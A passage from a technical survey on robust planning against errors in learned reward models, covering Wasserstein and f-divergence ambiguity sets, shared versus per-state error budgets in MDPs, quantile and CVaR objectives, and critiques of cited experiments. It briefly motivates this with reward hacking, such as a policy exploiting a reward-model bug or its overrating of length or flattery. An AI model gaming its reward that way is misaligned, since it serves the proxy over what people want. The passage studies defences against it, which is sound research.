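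Ruan and colleagues use the Mahalanobis norm when the centre is an elliptical distribution, such as the normal. They also cite an earlier result by Delage and Mannor that helps interpret the radius. If rewards are normally distributed, the return that a policy exceeds with 95% probability is its mean return minus 1.64 standard deviations, which is also the policy's score under a Mahalanobis radius of 1.64. For expected return, a Mahalanobis ball of radius δ is equivalent to a KL ball of radius ρ around a normal distribution, with δ = √(2ρ).

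To see the effect of correlation, let every error have a standard deviation of 1 and set δ = 1. If the errors are independent, the Mahalanobis norm is the ℓ2 norm, and the planner takes action 1 with probability 0.57 and action 2 with probability 0.43. If the errors on actions 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9 and action 3's error is independent of both, the best policy is about (0.84, 0, 0.16). The planner drops action 2 and hedges with action 3, even though action 3's estimate is only 0.2, because action 3 is likely to hold its value when action 1 turns out badly.

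Comparison data can't identify a constant added to every reward, so a designer might reasonably enter a large common error in Σ, which can stop the planner from hedging. Suppose the independent errors have a standard deviation of 1, as before, and all three rewards also share an error with a standard deviation of 3. At δ = 0.5, the plain ℓ2 planner splits its probability 65 to 35, but with the shared error included it goes back to taking action 1 every time. The shared error accounts for most of every policy's standard deviation, so hedging barely reduces that standard deviation. The designer should therefore fix the value of some reference behaviour before estimating Σ.

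### Limits, features and other centres

The dual-norm formula assumes that rewards can take any value and that each action's reward can vary separately. A more general duality covers other cases. For a Wasserstein ball of order q around any centre P₀, the worst-case expected return is

max over λ ≥ 0 of { E[ min over r of ( x · r + λ‖r − r̃‖^q ) ] − λδ^q }

where r̃ is drawn from P₀. The multiplier λ acts as a price on transport. The adversary may move each reward vector as far as it likes, but it pays λ for each unit of cost. This turns a search over all distributions in the ball into a search over one number, plus a separate minimisation for each possible r̃.

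When q = 1 and rewards have no limits, the minimum over r depends on how λ compares with ‖x‖\*. If λ is below ‖x‖\*, the adversary can keep moving r away from r̃ and lower the return by more than the penalty grows, so the minimum is minus infinity. If λ is at least ‖x‖\*, no move lowers the return by more than the penalty it adds, so r stays at r̃. The best choice is the smallest such λ, ‖x‖\*, which gives the return under P₀'s mean reward minus δ‖x‖\*.

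*Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* proved a version of this for order-1 balls centred on a set of samples. Its main result reduces the worst-case problem to a finite convex program for a wide class of objectives, and often to a linear program when the norm is ℓ1 or ℓ∞. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, extended the duality to balls with any centre and any order of at least 1, on very general spaces.

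**Bounded rewards.** Suppose that no reward can fall below a floor L. For an order-1 ball around r̂, the duality then gives a worst-case return of

max over 0 ≤ y ≤ x of { y · r̂ + L · Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ) − δ‖y‖\* }

In effect, the planner can value part of each action's probability at the floor, and the penalty then applies only to the rest. For the policy (0.9, 0.1, 0), with an ℓ1 radius of 1.5 and a floor of 0, the formula without limits gives −0.37, which is impossible when no reward is negative. The adversary can lower action 1's reward by only 1.0, which leaves 0.5 for action 2, so the true worst case is 0.03. The expression above gives the same value at y = (0.1, 0.1, 0).

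The floor raises the worst-case value of concentrated policies, but it doesn't change the best policy in the running example until δ reaches 2.0, the sum of the three estimates. From then on, the adversary can push every reward to 0, so all policies tie. With the ℓ∞ ball and a common floor, each reward falls to r̂ᵢ − δ or to the floor, whichever is higher, so no action can overtake action 1.

**Rewards linear in features.** Reward models often share errors across responses. If a model overrates 1,000 long responses by 0.1 each, the error has an ℓ1 size of 100, and any sensible ℓ1 ball excludes it. A designer can instead write each reward as θ · φ(a), where φ(a) lists the features of action a and θ holds their weights, and put the ball around the estimated weights. A small error in the weight on length then shifts all the long responses together. The same derivation gives the penalty

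δ‖φ̄(π)‖\*

where φ̄(π) is the average feature vector of the actions that the policy takes. Randomising among responses with the same features no longer reduces the penalty.

Suppose the features are accuracy and length, with estimated weights of 1 and 0.5. Let action 1 have features (0.5, 1.0), action 2 (0.8, 0) and action 3 (0.2, 0), which reproduces the estimated rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the weights contains (0.5, 0), under which the rewards are 0.25, 0.4 and 0.1. The planner now takes action 2, because half of action 1's estimate comes from a weight that might be zero. An ℓ∞ ball around the rewards did not change the planner's choice, but one around the weights does, because actions differ in how much they depend on the weights. The ball protects only against errors that the features can express, so it does not cover a reward model's overrating of flattery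 if no feature measures flattery.

When rewards are unbounded, the worst case depends on the centre only through its mean, so a ball around an ensemble ignores how much the members differ. An ensemble of A and B from the coupling example has mean (0.7, 0.7, 0.1), so an ℓ1 or ℓ2 ball treats actions 1 and 2 identically, even though the two members' rewards differ by 0.6 for action 1 and by only 0.2 for action 2.

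The ground norm can restore that information. Using the members' covariance as Σ gives the penalty δ(0.3π₁ + 0.1π₂ + 0.1π₃). At δ = 0.5, action 1 scores 0.55 and action 2 scores 0.65, so the planner prefers the action that the members agree on. But with two members, this Σ allows errors only along the line through A and B. Adding a small independent variance for each action lets the ball cover errors that the members share.

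### Whether Wasserstein balls hold more plausible members

Advocates of Wasserstein balls often say that the members of these balls are more reasonable than those of divergence balls. Ruan and colleagues give this as a reason for choosing Wasserstein balls, and Chen and Paschalidis make a similar argument. Both papers cite Gao and Kleywegt, whose evidence is an example about photographs.

Gao and Kleywegt give an example in which a camera loses contrast and the analyst knows only the recorded image's histogram of grey levels, which run from 0 to 255. They compare this histogram with those of the true image and a pathological image so dark that it shows little detail. The KL divergence is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any KL ball large enough to contain the true image also contains the pathological one. The order-1 Wasserstein distance is smaller for the true image,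 at 30.7, than for the dark one, at 84.0.

The example is convincing because the ground cost is right for cameras. Grey level 100 is similar to level 101, and a loss of contrast moves pixels a short way along the scale. KL does not account for that similarity, but a Wasserstein distance may not either. If the ground cost is 1 between any two distinct points, the order-1 Wasserstein distance equals total variation, which is an f-divergence. Any advantage in plausibility must therefore come from the ground cost.

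With reward errors, a poor ground norm can reproduce the fault that Gao and Kleywegt found in KL. A bias of 0.1 on 1,000 long responses is a believable error in a reward model, much more believable than an error of 10 on a single ordinary response.

| Ground norm | Size of the shared bias | Size of the single error |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 100 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 3.2 | 10 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 10 |

An ℓ1 ball that contains the believable error must also contain the unlikely one, along with much worse errors. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms correctly treat the believable error as the smaller of the two. If the designer is mainly worried about a single response that exploits a bug in the reward model, the single error is the believable one, and ℓ1 is the better choice.

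The order of the Wasserstein distance also affects how plausible the distributions in the ball are. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) points out a rarely mentioned downside of the variety of distributions in an order-1 ball, and contrasts this ball with the ball of order infinity. At order infinity, no probability mass can move further than δ, which excludes the lava distribution that fit in the order-1 ball of radius 0.4. But when rewards are unbounded, the order doesn't affect expected return, so a planner that maximizes expected return can focus on the norm.

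A designer can test a norm before using it by collecting errors found in earlier reward models, adding some that nobody would expect, and computing the norm of each. If the unexpected errors are smaller than the ones actually found, no radius will make the ball a good description of what might be wrong.

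## Wasserstein balls in many-step problems

The penalty δ‖x‖\* from the previous section also applies to many-step problems, where the occupancy measure x takes the place of the policy. The designer must also choose whether the adversary has a single error budget for the whole reward function or a separate one in each state. This choice affects which errors the ball covers, where the planner hedges, and which algorithms give the right answer.

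An ambiguity set with separate budgets is called rectangular because it is a product of smaller sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. A set is coupled if an error in one state leaves less room for error in the others. In both cases, if the planner maximises expected return, only the mean rewards matter, so each Wasserstein ball still reduces to a norm ball.

### Two states with the same rewards

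Suppose the planner faces two states equally often, and each offers the three actions of the running example, with estimated rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. We scale the occupancy measure so that its entries add up to 1, which means that always taking action 1 in a state gives that state-action pair an occupancy of 0.5. The ground norm is ℓ1 and the budget is 0.3.

With separate budgets, the adversary can lower rewards by 0.3 in each state. Each state is then the one-step problem at δ = 0.3. The planner hedges in both states because an even split between actions 1 and 2 guarantees 0.75, while action 1 alone guarantees 0.7.

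With a shared budget, the adversary can change rewards by 0.3 in total. If the planner always takes action 1, the adversary can lower action 1's reward by 0.3 in one of the states. This affects half of the planner's decisions, so the return falls by 0.15, to 0.85. Hedging in both states would reduce the largest occupancy from 0.5 to 0.25. That would reduce the worst-case loss by 0.075 but lower the estimated return by 0.1, so the planner doesn't hedge.

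| Policy | Estimated return | Worst case, separate budgets | Worst case, shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 in both states | 1.00 | 0.70 | **0.85** |
| Even split in one state only | 0.95 | 0.725 | 0.80 |
| Even split in both states | 0.90 | **0.75** | 0.825 |

With n equally visited states, the planner starts to hedge only when the shared budget exceeds 0.2n, so the budget has to grow with the number of states to have any effect. If the planner instead spends 90% of its time in one of two states, a shared budget of 0.3 makes it hedge only in that state, for a guarantee of 0.775. A separate budget of 0.3 for each state makes it hedge in both, however rarely it visits one of them.

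The shared ball and the separate budgets suit different errors. Suppose the reward model overrates action 1 by 0.25 in both states, perhaps because action 1 is always the longer answer. This error has a total ℓ1 size of 0.5, so it lies outside the shared ball, and the planner that always takes action 1 gets 0.75 instead of the guaranteed 0.85. The separate budgets cover the error. Researchers call the shared ball "coupled", but under it a larger error in one state leaves less of the budget for errors in the other, whereas a bias in a learned reward model tends to repeat across states.

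Separate budgets have the opposite fault, since they allow the largest possible error in every state at once. If errors in different states are unrelated, they are very unlikely to all be that large in a problem with hundreds of states. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the smallest rectangular set containing a coupled set can have a volume larger by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of states.

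### Separate budgets and the Bellman recursion

Planners often solve an MDP with a Bellman recursion, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it:

v(s) = max over π_s of Σₐ π_s(a) · q(s, a)

q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′), summed over next states s′

Here π_s is the policy's list of action probabilities in state s. Each pass through the states multiplies the largest error in the estimate of v by at most γ, whatever the initial guess.

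Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, proved that separate reward budgets require only a small change to this recursion. If the rewards in state s can be wrong by up to δ_s, the recursion becomes

v(s) = max over π_s of { Σₐ π_s(a) · q(s, a) − δ_s‖π_s‖\* }

The penalty doesn't depend on v, so the recursion converges as fast as before. The planner doesn't have to search for the worst reward, because the dual norm gives its effect.

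In each state, the planner solves the one-step problem from the previous section with q in place of r̂, so its hedging accounts for later consequences. Under an ℓ1 norm, it mixes its two best actions only if the gap between their q-values is smaller than δ_s. In the running example that gap is 0.2, so the planner hedges with a budget of 0.3. If action 2 also led to states worth 0.15 less after discounting, the gap would be 0.35 and the planner would always take action 1.

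A designer can also give each state-action pair its own budget. The penalty then lowers each reward by a fixed margin, as the error bars in the previous section did, and some deterministic policy is always optimal. Derman and her co-authors also show that entropy bonuses and KL penalties on policies correspond to sets of possible rewards, although these sets change with the policy.

The formula saves much computation. In *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, an extended version of the earlier paper, Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) timed three planners on a 5 × 5 grid in which both rewards and transitions were uncertain. Ordinary planning took 0.01 seconds, planning with the penalties took 0.03, and a robust planner that ran a numerical optimiser for every worst case took 118.6. The gap was smaller in a deep-learning version. On Cartpole, a standard pole-balancing task, one learning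 step took 0.25 milliseconds with ordinary learning, 0.83 with the penalties and 7.7 with the optimiser.

These experiments are good evidence about speed but not about protection from reward errors. In the grid test, every state-action pair had the same reward radius, so the same amount was subtracted from every reward. To test robustness, Derman and colleagues changed the dynamics, for instance by altering gravity, but not the rewards.

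The pessimism that comes from giving the adversary a separate budget in each state can still be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot avoided lava most reliably when the adversary could change the reward at every time step, much like an adversary with separate budgets.

### A shared budget as a convex program

With a shared budget, the planner can solve for the occupancy measure directly. Ruan and colleagues write the worst-case problem as the convex program

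max over x in X of { x · r̂ − δ‖x‖\* }

The set X contains every non-negative x that satisfies, for each state s,

Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) · x(s′, a′), summed over all pairs (s′, a′)

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. In the equation, visits to s come either from starting there or from arriving from another state. The planner recovers the policy by dividing each x(s, a) by the total for its state.

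With an ℓ1 ground norm, the problem is still a linear program. It needs one extra variable m, which must be at least as large as every x(s, a), and the objective becomes x · r̂ − δm. With an ℓ2 norm, it is a second-order cone program, a slightly more general type that commercial solvers also handle well.

Coupling causes no difficulty here because the uncertain rewards appear only in the objective. If the transition probabilities were also uncertain, the adversary's choice would change X too, and robust planning with general coupled sets would be NP-hard.

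However, the recursion gives the wrong answer when states share a budget, because it computes the worst reward in one state at a time and so lets the adversary use the whole budget in every state. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* that a robust Bellman recursion on a coupled set converges to the value of the smallest rectangular set containing that set.

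In the two-state example, the recursion returns a value of 0.75 and a policy that hedges in both states. The correct value is 0.85, and the optimal policy doesn't hedge. Under the shared budget, the hedging policy guarantees only 0.825, so the planner would give up 0.1 of estimated return and get a worse guarantee. In a problem with 100 states, the recursion would give the adversary 100 times its intended ℓ1 budget.

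Gadot and colleagues compare the penalties from different ways of dividing the budget. In the table, x(s) is the total occupancy of state s.

| Budget for | Penalty | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Each state-action pair | Σ x(s, a) · δ(s, a) | Avoids pairs with large margins of error |
| Each state | Σ x(s) · δ_s · ‖π_s‖\* | Mixes actions within a state |
| The whole reward function | δ‖x‖\* | Spreads visits over states and actions |

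With a shared budget, a planner may take a different route to avoid relying too heavily on one state. The designer also has only one radius to set. But a single radius doesn't reflect how much data supports the estimate in each state, though a weighted norm can.

### Planning with a shared budget when the problem is large

The convex program needs a variable for every state-action pair and a full model of the transitions. Gadot and colleagues offer an alternative that improves a policy step by step. For a fixed policy and an ℓ2 ball, the worst reward has the same form as in a one-step problem:

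r̂(s, a) − δ · x(s, a) / ‖x‖₂

Once the planner has the worst-case reward for a policy, an ordinary recursion correctly evaluates that policy. But the same recursion can't find the best policy, because changing the policy also changes the occupancy measure, and therefore the worst-case reward.

The method therefore uses policy gradients. At each step, it computes the current policy's occupancy measure and worst reward, then adjusts the policy as if that reward were fixed. This works for small steps because the worst reward already minimises the return, so a slight shift in it has no first-order effect on the return.

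The paper proves that, for every ℓp ball with p strictly between 1 and infinity, the gap to the best worst-case return shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k steps. The proof doesn't cover ℓ1, where the penalty has a kink whenever two state-action pairs tie for the highest occupancy, so the linear program is the safer choice there. Evaluating a policy takes about as long as it would without worst-case protection, but the bound on the number of steps grows much faster with problem size. For S states and A actions, it is proportional to (SA)^2.5 · A under an ℓ2 norm, compared with SA for ordinary policy gradients.

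For large problems, Gadot and colleagues train one network to estimate q-values and another to estimate how often the policy visits each state. Their update for the second network appears to be wrong. It estimates a state's frequency from the frequency of the next state, when it should use the preceding states. If every episode starts in state A and then stays in state B, the update gives B a frequency of zero, even though the planner spends nearly all its time there. If their code follows this formula, their larger experiments didn't test the penalty in their theory.

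Their experiment doesn't have this problem, because it calculates frequencies exactly. They trained policies on randomly generated MDPs with 5, 10 or 15 states and 5 actions, using ℓ2 balls around an estimated reward with either one budget shared across states or an equal budget for each state. They then tested each policy on 1,000 rewards drawn from a normal distribution with correlated errors. Policies trained with a shared budget had a higher average return over the worst 5% of draws, and their results depended less on the radius. This result favours shared budgets even though the errors were correlated, but the MDPs were tiny and the errors had no systematic bias.

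The larger experiments used two simulated control tasks, driving a car out of a valley (MountainCar) and making a four-legged robot run forward (Ant). Gadot and colleagues added a penalty for some range of behaviour, such as accelerating too gently, and changed the range between training and testing. Their method beat PPO and training on varied rewards when the test range was far from the training range. It also beat PPO when the reward had not changed. Robustness to reward errors can't explain that result, so the method may have helped by making training more stable or by encouraging exploration.

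*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) extends robust planning with coupled sets to undiscounted long-run average return. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also couples rewards across states, but it constrains their correlation with the estimate instead of their distance from it.

### Quantiles and stricter risk levels

A planner may care less about its expected return than about a return it can rely on. Suppose it wants the highest y that its return will reach with probability at least 1 − ε, under every distribution Q in the Wasserstein ball:

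max y, subject to P_Q(x · r ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε for every Q in the ball

Ruan and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, this is the same as removing the ball and demanding a smaller ε. The distribution at the centre must be elliptical, a family that includes the normal and Student's t distributions. The ground norm must be the Mahalanobis norm with the same matrix Σ as the centre, and ε must be below 0.5. The problem is then the second-order cone program

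max over x in X of { x · r̄₀ − η√(xᵀΣx) }

where r̄₀ is the centre's mean reward. For a normal centre, η is the number of standard deviations that the planner subtracts from its mean return. Without a ball, it is the 1.64 from the previous section when ε = 5%. With a ball, it is larger. The condition on ε keeps η positive. If η were negative, the planner would be rewarded for uncertainty and the problem would no longer be convex.

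To find η, consider how the adversary lowers a quantile. It takes the returns just above the target and moves them down to it, until a fraction ε of all returns is at or below the target. Let η₀ be the value without a ball, and let Φ and φ be the standard normal distribution function and density. For a normal centre, the cost of this movement is

η · (Φ(η) − Φ(η₀)) + φ(η) − φ(η₀)

The planner sets this equal to δ and solves for η by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range that contains the answer. The same η applies to every policy because, in the matching norm, lowering any policy's return by one of its own standard deviations takes a shift of size 1.

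The table gives the results for ε = 5%.

| Radius δ | Standard deviations subtracted | Equivalent risk level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 2.15 | 1.6% |
| 0.05 | 3.06 | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 4.06 | 0.002% |

A small radius has a large effect on the 5% quantile of return because the adversary needs to move only a few draws. A radius of 0.05 lowers the worst-case expected return by 0.05 standard deviations but the 5% quantile by 1.41. A designer who chose the radius by its effect on expected return would get a far more cautious planner than intended.

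Suppose the three reward errors in the running example are independent and normal, each with standard deviation 0.2. Without a ball, the best policy for the 5% quantile takes action 1 with probability 0.74 and action 2 with probability 0.26, and the quantile is 0.69. At δ = 0.05, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, and the guaranteed quantile is 0.48.

The equivalence also means that the ball adds no new policies. Ruan and colleagues use this in their experiments, where they tune the risk level and ignore the radius. The ball does justify the stricter level, since it covers every distribution within δ of the centre, including non-elliptical ones. But Σ still determines the policy, and a smaller ε may not fix the problem if the designer has underestimated the correlation between errors.

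Ruan and colleagues prefer quantiles to CVaR because quantiles are easier to estimate from limited data. In a test with two actions with heavy-tailed rewards, a planner given 1,000 samples of each picked the better action more often by comparing 10% quantiles than by comparing CVaR. But a quantile ignores how bad the outcomes beyond it are. Under the earlier distribution with a 3.6% chance of lava, action 1's 5% quantile is still 1.0, while its average over the worst 5% of draws is −7. An elliptical centre can't represent a small, separate chance of disaster, so this program is unsuitable for a designer who fears one.

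### How the methods compare

Ruan and colleagues also combine the two objectives in a return-risk model, which maximises a weighted average of worst-case expected return and worst-case quantile. With weight α on expected return, the program is

max over x in X of { x · r̄₀ − αδ‖x‖₂ − (1 − α)η√(xᵀΣx) }

They compared this model with four others. Two were its own components, one for expected return and one for quantiles. Another was BROIL, a 2020 method that weighs average return against CVaR over a sample of rewards but has no ball around the sample. The last was a robust MDP that planned for the worst reward in a 99% confidence ellipsoid.

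The first test used random MDPs with 10 states, 10 actions and correlated normal rewards. The second was a machine-replacement problem, in which a factory decides at each of 50 states whether to repair a machine. Both tests gave the planners between 100 and 500 samples of the rewards. The researchers repeated each test 100 times and measured the average return and the 5%, 10% and 15% quantiles.

The return-risk model did best on every measure in both tests. This is partly expected, because the model includes its two components as special cases and cross-validation chose the weight between them. The comparison with BROIL is more informative. The return-risk model achieved higher quantiles, but scoring on quantiles puts BROIL at a disadvantage because it optimises CVaR.

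The robust MDP was too cautious and did badly on most measures in the random MDPs, but this was due more to the size of its ellipsoid than to the robust approach itself. The ellipsoid was fixed at 99%, while the other methods' settings were tuned. That percentage is also misleading. Both problems have 100 state-action pairs, and an ellipsoid that contains 99% of normally distributed reward vectors in 100 dimensions has a Mahalanobis radius of about 11.7. The planner therefore subtracts at least 11.7 standard deviations from its return, although 2.33 would be enough for 99% confidence in the return of any one policy.

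The return-risk program takes much longer to solve as the problem grows. With 40 states and 40 actions, the commercial solver MOSEK took 0.6 seconds and the researchers' algorithm took 2.8. With 160 of each, or 25,600 state-action pairs, MOSEK took 444 seconds, while their algorithm took 168 and came within 0.4% of the optimum. A language model has far too many possible responses for either approach, unless the designer narrows them to a short list or describes them by a small number of features.

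## KL and other f-divergence balls around an ensemble or posterior

An f-divergence ball starts from a set of candidate rewards, each with a probability, such as an ensemble of reward models or a posterior inferred from data. The adversary can change the probabilities but not the candidates, so all of the ball's protection comes from disagreement among them. A Wasserstein ball, by contrast, lets the adversary move to rewards outside the set.

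Suppose four equally weighted reward models score action 1 at 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and −0.2, and all score action 2 at 0.8 and action 3 at 0.2. Their average is still r̂ = (1.0, 0.8, 0.2), so a planner that maximises average return takes action 1, even though the fourth model scores it lower than the other two actions.

Let pᵢ be the probability of hypothesis i at the centre, qᵢ the probability that the adversary gives it, and Rᵢ = x · rᵢ the policy's return if hypothesis i is right. The divergence is

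D(Q, P₀) = Σᵢ pᵢ · φ(qᵢ/pᵢ)

where φ is convex and φ(1) = 0. For a continuous posterior, an integral replaces the sum.

### The KL worst case

KL is the most common choice, both in distributionally robust optimisation generally and in robust MDPs, according to the review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024). One attraction is that the worst case has a simple formula. The easiest version to derive lets the adversary choose any Q but charges λ for each unit of divergence:

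min over Q of { E_Q[R] + λ · KL(Q‖P₀) }

Define a tilted distribution Q\* by

q\*ᵢ = pᵢ · exp(−Rᵢ/λ) / Z, with Z = Σⱼ pⱼ · exp(−Rⱼ/λ)

Writing out KL(Q‖Q\*) and rearranging shows that, for every Q,

E_Q[R] + λ · KL(Q‖P₀) = −λ log Z + λ · KL(Q‖Q\*)

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when Q = Q\*. The adversary therefore chooses Q\*, and the penalised worst case is

−λ log E[exp(−R/λ)]

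Multiplying each weight by exp(−Rᵢ/λ) is called exponential tilting. For action 1 at λ = 1, tilting raises the dissenting model's weight from 0.25 to 0.62. Action 1's expected reward falls to 0.40, and the adversary's divergence penalty adds 0.31, for a total of 0.71, which is less than action 2's 0.8.

Tilting multiplies the existing weights, so a hypothesis with zero weight stays at zero. The expected reward vector under any Q in the ball is a weighted average of the candidates. In the example, the candidates differ only on action 1, so no radius protects against an error in action 2's score. A planner that switches to action 2 relies entirely on the candidates' shared score for that action being correct.

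If the designer sets a radius ρ instead of a price, the worst case is

max over λ > 0 of { −λ log E[exp(−R/λ)] − λρ }

The expression is concave in λ, so a one-dimensional search finds the maximum. At ρ = 0.1, the best λ is 1.73, the dissenting model gets a weight of 0.46, and action 1's worst case is 0.67. Action 1's worst case stops falling when the radius reaches log 4, or about 1.39, where it is −0.2.

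A given radius corresponds to a different penalty coefficient λ for each policy, because the adversary gains more from reweighting when the policy's returns vary more. Fixing the radius is therefore not equivalent to fixing one λ for all policies.

### Chi-squared, total variation and capped weights

**Chi-squared.** With φ(t) = (t − 1)², the adversary's weights are

qᵢ = pᵢ · (1 − (Rᵢ − μ) · √(ρ/V))

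where μ and V are the mean and variance of the return across hypotheses. The worst case is μ − √(ρV), the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. For action 1, V is 0.48, so a radius of 0.1 gives 0.78.

This formula holds only while every weight is non-negative, which requires ρ ≤ V/(R_max − μ)², where R_max is the highest return. For action 1 the limit is 3, the radius at which the dissenting model has all the weight. The limit can be much lower when the dissenting model scores the action above the others instead of below them. Scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 2.2 have the same mean and variance, but their limit is 1/3. At a radius of 1 the formula gives 0.31, but the true worst case is 0.6, the lowest score from any of the four models.

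For **total variation**, φ(t) = |t − 1|/2, and the adversary moves probability ρ from the hypotheses with the highest returns to the one with the lowest. Moving 0.1 from a score of 1.4 to a score of −0.2 lowers action 1's expected score by 0.16, so its worst case is 0.84. This assumes, as is usual, that the ball contains only distributions over the four models.

**A capped density ratio.** The designer can also cap each of the adversary's weights at c times its original value. With c = 2, the dissenting model's weight can reach 0.5, and action 1's worst case is 0.6. The worst-case expected value under this cap is the CVaR, the average over the worst fraction β = 1/c of outcomes. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this equivalence to treat CVaR as an expectation under an adversary's distribution.

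CVaR needs some care with ensembles. A common definition averages all outcomes at or below the β-quantile. For action 1 the median score is 1.4, and all four scores are at or below it, so this definition gives 1.0 instead of 0.6. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that reward posteriors are often discrete, and it uses a formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev that works for any distribution:

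max over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − R)] / β }

At β = 0.5 the best σ is 1.4, and the result is 1.4 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.6.

The table compares the four balls. Its last two columns give the radius or cap above which the planner prefers action 2, and the radius or cap at which action 1's worst case reaches −0.2.

| Ball | Dissenting model's weight | Action 1's worst case | Prefers action 2 above | Reaches −0.2 at |
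|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, radius 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.038 | 1.39 |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.083 | 3 |
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Density cap of 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 4 |

A radius of 0.1 has a different effect in each row. For small radii, the KL worst case is roughly μ − √(2ρV), so a KL radius of 0.1 lowers the score about as much as a chi-squared radius of 0.2. Total variation lowers the score in proportion to ρ instead of √ρ, so the reduction is far smaller when the radius is tiny.

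The more important difference is how the balls treat unlikely hypotheses. Suppose the planner thinks there is a small chance that action 1 is the lava. The next table shows how far the adversary can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at 25%, 1% or 0.1%.

| Ball | From 25% | From 1% | From 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, radius 0.1 | 46% | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.1 | 39% | 4.1% | 1.1% |
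| Total variation, radius 0.1 | 35% | 11% | 10.1% |
| Density cap of 2 | 50% | 2% | 0.2% |

Of the four, the density cap protects most against a model that holds a quarter of the weight and least against a disaster with a probability of 0.1%. It suits a designer who trusts the small probabilities to within a factor of two. Total variation treats 1% and 0.1% almost alike, so almost any disaster included in the ensemble will determine the plan. KL falls in between, which seems right for a rough posterior, where a stated 0.1% might really be 2%.

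The worst case also depends on the posterior's tails. If the probability of very low rewards falls more slowly than exponentially, as under a Student's t distribution, then E[exp(−R/λ)] is infinite for every λ, and the worst-case expected reward over any KL ball with a positive radius is minus infinity. The chi-squared worst case is finite if the variance is finite. CVaR needs only a finite mean, which is why Hahami and colleagues suggest it for heavy-tailed rewards.

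CVaR also has the longest record in inverse reinforcement learning. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) introduced BROIL, which is difficult to use in practice mainly because computing the posterior usually requires solving an MDP repeatedly. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns an approximate posterior instead. In random gridworlds, its policies did only slightly worse than policies based on a much more exact posterior, including when they maximised the average over the worst 10% of the posterior.

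In those gridworlds, the policy that was best under the true reward scored poorly against the posterior, especially on CVaR, because the demonstrations had not ruled out some rewards under which it does badly. A cautious planner gives up return under the true reward to guard against those false rewards.

### One dual formula for every f-divergence

Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, derived a formula that covers all these cases. For a planner that maximises return, the worst case is

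max over λ ≥ 0 and η of { η − λρ − λ Σᵢ pᵢ · φ\*((η − Rᵢ)/λ) }

Here φ\* is the conjugate of φ:

φ\*(s) = max over t ≥ 0 of { st − φ(t) }

The derivation introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ for the adversary's divergence constraint and another, η, for the requirement that the weights add up to 1. Once both multipliers are fixed, the adversary can choose each ratio qᵢ/pᵢ separately, and φ\* gives the result of that choice. This reduces a search over K weights to a search over two numbers.

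| Ball | φ(t) | φ\*(s) | Type of program |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | t log t − t + 1 | eˢ − 1 | Smooth convex |
| Reversed KL | −log t + t − 1 | −log(1 − s), for s < 1 | Smooth convex |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | s + s²/4 for s ≥ −2, otherwise −1 | Second-order cone |
| Total variation | half of abs(t − 1) | max(s, −1/2), for s ≤ 1/2 | Linear |
| Density cap c | 0 for t ≤ c, otherwise infinite | c · max(0, s) | Linear |

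Putting eˢ − 1 into the dual and solving for η gives the KL formula with its one-dimensional search. Putting in c · max(0, s) gives Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, with η in the role of σ. (Ben-Tal and colleagues define total variation without the factor of a half, so a radius of 0.1 here is 0.2 in their paper.)

Reversing the arguments of KL slightly lowers the worst case for action 1, to 0.65 at a radius of 0.1. At large radii, the worst case now approaches −0.2 without reaching it, because the reversed divergence becomes infinite if any model loses all its weight.

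The calculation takes little compute for K hypotheses. For a fixed policy, evaluating the dual at a given λ and η requires only the K returns and K evaluations of φ\*. The returns are linear in the occupancy measure x, and the dual is jointly concave in x, λ and η, so a planner can find the policy and both dual variables in one convex program. Besides x, the program needs only λ, η and at most a few extra variables per hypothesis. With a language model, most of the compute goes to running K reward models on every response.

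The same derivation works when a designer adds linear limits on the weights or intersects several balls, with one multiplier for each ball. For example, adding a density cap of 1.6 to the KL ball of radius 0.1 limits the dissenting model's weight to 0.40 and raises action 1's worst case from 0.67 to 0.76.

Ben-Tal and colleagues had in mind problems like stock control, where the scenarios are levels of demand and the probabilities come from historical frequencies. In that setting, it is reasonable to assume that the list of scenarios is complete. A list of reward models is far from complete, so a formula that works well for inventories can overstate how well a plan is protected against errors in the reward.

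### One adversary for the whole policy or one for each action

When a policy mixes several actions, the designer must decide whether the adversary picks one set of weights for the whole policy or a separate set for each action. Hahami and colleagues use a separate set for each action, adjusting each response's score independently.

With a separate adversary for each action and λ = 1, the adjusted scores are 0.71, 0.8 and 0.2. The policy's score is linear in the action probabilities, so the planner always takes action 2, which has the highest score.

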